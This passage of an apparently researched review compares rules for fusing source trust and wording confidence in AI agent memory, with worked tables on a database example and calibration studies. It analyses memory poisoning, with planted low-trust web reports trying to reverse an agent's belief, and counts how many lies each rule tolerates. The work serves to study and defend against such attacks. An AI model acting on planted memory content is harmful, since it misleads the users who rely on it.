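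| SuperLocalMemory | What enters the memory | The agent that passes it on can store it, but may lose trust for contradicting older records |
| Sunil and colleagues' score | What enters the memory | It depends on how confident the model is |
| Louck's rule | Consequential actions | The agent can read and repeat it, but needs confirmation or the user's approval to act on it |

Protecting actions lets the agent still learn from honest low-trust sources, but the user gets an extra question when other sources haven't confirmed the report. Removing confirmation by trusted parties lowered the task completion rate in Louck's tests from 96% to 77%, so much of the system's usefulness depends on such parties being available.

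MAP-Graph tries to protect both by requiring a trust of 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for most actions and 0.85 for high-risk ones. Requiring more trust for riskier uses is sensible, since a wrong answer usually does less harm than a wrong payment. But with the published default settings, the penalty for an untrusted source keeps any memory based on one from scoring above 0.285, so a web page on its own can't support even an answer.

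Louck's rule gives answers almost no protection. The agent may tell the user that the database is MongoDB because a web page says so, and Louck recommends only that the agent show where the claim came from. If the user believes the answer and changes the settings by hand, the false report has still caused the action without going through the check.

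## The same reports under every rule

Researchers tested the memory systems described so far against different attacks and on different benchmarks, so their scores don't show which rule is better. A small calculation can apply every rule to the same reports. Its set-up follows Singh's poisoning test, but the results were calculated for this comparison and are not published findings.

An agent starts with no preference between two possible databases, PostgreSQL and MongoDB. Four reports name PostgreSQL. They come through a channel with a trust of 0.9, and their wording scores 0.95. Then reports naming MongoDB arrive through a channel with a trust of 0.2, and their wording scores 0.96. All the reports are independent. How many MongoDB reports does it take to reverse the agent's belief?

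### How each rule counts

The rules turn trust and wording into evidence as follows:

- **Wording alone:** the wording score is the chance that the report is right.
- **Minimum:** the smaller of trust and wording is the chance that the report is right.
- **Product:** trust × wording is the chance that the report is right.
- **Discounting, then Bayes' rule:** an informative source is right as often as its wording suggests, and an uninformative one flips a coin. The chance that the report is right is trust × wording + (1 − trust) × 0.5.
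- **Discounting, then Dempster's rule:** a mass of trust × wording goes to the named database and the rest to "don't know".

Under the first four rules, each report multiplies the odds of its claim by the chance that the report is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Under Dempster's rule, the factor is 1 divided by the share that the report leaves on "don't know", because the database with the smaller product of these shares comes out ahead.

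| Rule | Factor for one PostgreSQL report | Factor for all four | Factor for one MongoDB report | MongoDB reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording alone | 0.95/0.05 = 19 | 130,321 | 0.96/0.04 = 24 | 4 |
| Discounting, then Bayes | 0.905/0.095 = 9.53 | 8,236 | 0.592/0.408 = 1.45 | 25 |
| Discounting, then Dempster | 1/0.145 = 6.90 | 2,262 | 1/0.808 = 1.24 | 37 |
| Minimum | 0.9/0.1 = 9 | 6,561 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | Never |
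| Product | 0.855/0.145 = 5.90 | 1,209 | 0.192/0.808 = 0.24 | Never |

Dempster's rule needs more reports than Bayes' rule because, as before, it has no model of what a guesser would say.

An attacker gains little from more confident wording once the agent has discounted a report for trust. With a perfect wording score of 1, the attacker would need 23 reports instead of 25 under Bayes' rule, and 35 instead of 37 under Dempster's. If the reports partly depended on each other, as in the tests by Shao and colleagues, an agent that allowed for this would need more of them.

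The word "never" in the table depends on what the agent takes a grade of 0.2 to mean. If it means that the report is right 20% of the time, the report counts against its own claim, because the neutral point with two possible values is 0.5. If the agent instead treats the combined grade as the chance that the source is informative, and assumes that the source otherwise reports either value with equal probability, 30 MongoDB reports reverse the belief under the minimum and 27 under the product. Low grades also add up under noisy-OR, the rule used in *Belief Memory*. If the agent combined the minimum grades with plain noisy-OR, MongoDB's total would overtake PostgreSQL's after 42 reports.

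The strict reading can also backfire, as it does in Nous. Under the product, five low-trust reports that correctly repeat "PostgreSQL" would be enough to make the agent favour MongoDB.

### Lies and corrections look the same

Under each rule, the number of reports needed is the same whether the MongoDB reports are lies or the company really has changed its database, because the rule uses only the trust and the wording, which are the same in both cases. Without further information, an agent can resist lies better only by learning about real changes more slowly. If one low-trust report arrived each week, an agent using discounting and Bayes' rule would keep an outdated belief for almost six months.

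Singh demonstrated both effects in a small coding assistant. When a web page falsely reported a move to MongoDB, the assistant answered correctly with Nous but incorrectly with a memory that kept every statement. When a low-trust report was a genuine correction, it answered incorrectly with Nous but correctly with the other memory. In the larger test of true corrections, the corrections came through a channel with a trust of 0.3. Nous's accuracy fell to 21% where the other statements were very noisy, but only to 88% where conflicts were rare.

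Training a language model to stand firm can have a similar drawback. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open-weight models to keep a correct answer when a user merely insisted on a wrong one. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B then gave in 32.9 percentage points less often. But when its answer was wrong and it received real evidence, it also corrected itself 49 to 54 points less often.

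Only some of the messages in that study contained evidence, a difference the model could detect. When the researchers trained Llama on both kinds together, it gave in 26.4 points less often on the same questions and became slightly better at using evidence. But with Qwen3-8B, joint training failed to improve both abilities on three of the four datasets. In an earlier study, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), training a model only to resist persuasion left it with low accuracy when it needed to correct a wrong answer. Training it both to resist and to accept persuasion gave the best overall results.

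An agent with a plain trust score can get more information by checking. Discounting and Bayes' rule help it decide when to check, because under them its belief shifts gradually long before it reverses. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) uses a standard rule, which is to request a review when the probability of an error is greater than the cost of the review divided by the cost of the error. If a check costs a tenth as much as a wrong answer about the database, the agent should check after 19 MongoDB reports, when its belief in MongoDB first passes 0.1. One trusted report is worth about six low-trust ones, so a single trusted confirmation would then reverse the belief. Under the minimum or the product, each MongoDB report makes the agent more certain of PostgreSQL, so it would never have a reason to check.

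### One report against another

The difference already appears when one trusted report names PostgreSQL and one low-trust report then names MongoDB. For Dempster's rule, the table splits the mass on "don't know" equally between the databases.

| Rule | Belief in PostgreSQL after the trusted report | After the low-trust MongoDB report |
|---|---|---|
| Wording alone | 0.950 | 0.442 |
| Minimum | 0.900 | 0.973 |
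| Product | 0.855 | 0.961 |
| Discounting, then Bayes | 0.905 | 0.868 |
| Discounting, then Dempster | 0.928 | 0.897 |

The contradiction strengthens the original belief under the minimum and the product, but weakens it slightly under discounting with either fusion rule. When only the wording is considered, the more confident report prevails.

If two equally trusted reports contradict each other, the first four rules leave the agent at 0.5, the same as with no reports. Dempster's rule gives 0.46 to each database's answer and leaves 0.08 on "don't know", so balanced evidence still gives different masses from no evidence. To get a probability, the agent has to divide that 0.08 between the two answers. Tammet and colleagues show that an equal division is exactly right if two contradicting sources can't both be informative and each answer is equally likely when neither is. With a third possible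 answer, Dempster's rule can still fail as in Zadeh's case if the agent trusts its sources completely.

### Calibration after one report

Counting the reports needed for a reversal shows only which side of one half a belief is on, so two rules can agree on that and still give very different probabilities. Tammet and colleagues prove that averaging two probabilities always puts the result on the same side of one half as multiplying their odds. But for two reports of 0.8, averaging gives 0.80, while multiplying the odds gives a probability of 0.94.

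To compare calibration, suppose that the agent starts undecided and receives a single low-trust MongoDB report. If the agent states a belief of q and such reports are right with a frequency of p, its expected Brier score is:

expected Brier score = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is unavoidable uncertainty. The second is the penalty for misjudging the channel.

| Rule | Stated belief in MongoDB | Brier score if the channel is right 60% of the time | Brier score if it is right 20% of the time |
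|---|---|---|---|
| Wording alone | 0.96 | 0.370 | 0.738 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.160 |
| Product | 0.192 | 0.406 | 0.160 |
| Discounting, then Bayes | 0.592 | 0.240 | 0.314 |
| Discounting, then Dempster | 0.596 | 0.240 | 0.317 |
| Ignoring the report | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The last two columns correspond to the two meanings of "reliability 0.2". If 0.2 is the chance that the source is informative, the source is right 60% of the time. Discounting then scores best, and the minimum and the product do worse than ignoring the report. If 0.2 is the chance that the source is right, the minimum and the product score best, and discounting does worse than ignoring the report.

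Discounting has the better score whenever the channel is right more than about 40% of the time. An attacker can push a channel below that level by planting lies. If a channel's honest reports are right 60% of the time, the channel is right 40% of the time overall when a third of its reports are planted lies, and 20% when two thirds are. The better rule for the same web channel could therefore be different during an attack than in an ordinary week.

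The agent can find out which case applies by checking some of the channel's reports. If two of ten independent reports are true, that favours a 20% rate of true reports over a 60% rate by 28 to 1. If six are true, it favours 60% by 46 to 1. A few such checks may improve calibration more than a better fusion rule would.

### Calibration on real questions

Which rule is calibrated also depends on how the reports relate to each other. Tammet and colleagues simulated several situations and measured how much more slowly a bettor's wealth would grow in each if the bets were based on the wrong rule's probabilities. Multiplying the odds was exactly right for two independent pieces of evidence with an even prior. Averaging was right when an ambiguous question had two equally likely meanings and each source answered a different one. After 100 rounds with independent evidence, a bettor who averaged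 would have about 1/478 as much money as one who multiplied the odds.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested several fusion rules on 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In half of them, the court found that a state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Two language models read the facts of the cases and scored how strongly each paragraph suggested a violation. The rules then combined these scores.

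Saka measured expected calibration error as well as the Brier score. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and how often the answers are right, with answers grouped by their stated confidence.

| Method, using Claude Opus 4.8 | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability for the whole case | 0.158 | 0.197 |
| A pipeline that included Bayesian odds and Dempster's rule | 0.457 | 0.451 |
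| A plain average of the paragraph scores | 0.160 | 0.205 |

Saka blames a mismatched prior. The court had found a violation in 89.8% of the training cases, and the Bayesian formula used that figure as its prior. It also treated every paragraph score as a probability that already included this prior. A paragraph scored 0.70 therefore counted as evidence against a violation, although the model's score probably indicated evidence in favour.

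In one case where the court did find a violation, the formula gave a probability of only 0.121, although all nine paragraphs scored above 0.5 and their average was 0.791. If the formula had used an even prior and treated 0.5 as neutral, the same scores would have given odds of about 5 million to 1 in favour of a violation. Those odds are also far too confident, because paragraphs about one case overlap. In this example the mismatch pulled the belief towards the less common outcome, although the paper describes it as pulling beliefs towards the more common one.

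Dempster's rule did badly in a separate test on 1,000 cases, where a simple program scored the paragraphs by the words they contained. It ranked a random violation case above a random non-violation case only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 83% for the average. When a further step used the combined score to commit to one outcome, about three quarters of the answers were wrong. The rule treated each paragraph as an independent source, and cases had 20 to 25 paragraphs on average. Although the average ranked cases much better, its probabilities were still poor, with a Brier score of 0.111, worse than the 0.092 from answering 0.898 for every case.

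### Correcting overconfidence

In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) measured the effect of overlapping evidence more directly. Pairs of language models answered questions, read each other's reasoning and answered again. The researchers calibrated each model's confidence separately, then kept its second answer only if the model's confidence had risen enough. When the two remaining answers agreed, the system added their log-odds.

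The combined confidence was too high because the models' errors were correlated. Elahi and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a number w, which they fitted on questions with known answers. The fitted w was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. If two models each give the same answer a confidence of 0.8, adding their log-odds gives a combined confidence of 0.94, and multiplying that sum by 0.65 lowers the confidence to 0.86.

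The correction cut the main method's expected calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 when confidence came from the probabilities of the generated words, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when it came from the models' own ratings. The answers stayed the same, because multiplying by a positive number can't change which side is favored.

For the same reason, the correction wouldn't protect the agent in the database test. If the agent multiplied its total log-odds by 0.65, it would be less certain at every step, but 25 MongoDB reports would still reverse its belief. A value fitted to two debating models would also correct far too little for 50 copies of one web page.

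The method with the lowest calibration error doesn't always give the best probabilities. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, reporting one model's confidence after an ordinary debate gave a calibration error of 0.012 and a Brier score of 0.174. The corrected combination had a higher calibration error, 0.041, but a better Brier score, 0.131, because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

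A source's reliability can also vary with the question. In *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts*, Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to act as a medical, a physics and a computer science expert, then combined the three experts' answers to exam questions in several ways. The fusion method with the lowest expected calibration error learned from labelled examples how to combine the answers depending on the question.

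This method answered 64.8% of questions correctly, compared with 65.9% for noisy-OR and 66.5% for a weighted average with fixed weights. Those gaps are smaller than the variation between the three trials, so they are weak evidence of which rule is most accurate. Noisy-OR's results also need rescaling before they can serve as probabilities. If all three experts are undecided between four answers, it gives each answer 0.58. All three experts were the same model, so they probably shared some mistakes.

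The table compares the rules on the four tests introduced at the start, using the database example where possible. The last row shows the minimum rule that agents in a network apply to each other's beliefs.

| Rule | Confident lies | Conflict | Calibration | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording alone | 4 reverse the belief | The more confident wording wins | Good only if confidence matches accuracy | Fast, for truths and lies alike |
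| Minimum of trust and wording, read as the chance of being right | Never reverse the belief with two values | A low-trust report strengthens the opposite claim | Good if low-trust sources usually lie, poor if they guess | Low-trust corrections never succeed with two values |
| Product of trust and wording, read the same way | Never reverse the belief with two values | As under the minimum | As under the minimum, but also underrates honest sources that hedge | As under the minimum |
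| Discounting, then Bayes | 25 reverse the belief | A low-trust report weakens the belief slightly | Good if low-trust sources guess, poor if they lie; overconfident if reports overlap | 25 low-trust corrections, or 5 trusted ones |
| Discounting, then Dempster | 37 reverse the belief | Separates conflict from ignorance, but can fail if a source rules out the truth | Similar after one report; poor in the court cases with many overlapping facts | 37 low-trust corrections, or 5 trusted ones |
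| Minimum across agents' beliefs | One liar can veto the truth unless a filter drops extreme beliefs | The agent with the strongest doubt decides | Too cautious when agents have independent evidence against the same claim | As fast as the best-informed agent, but often slower with the filter |
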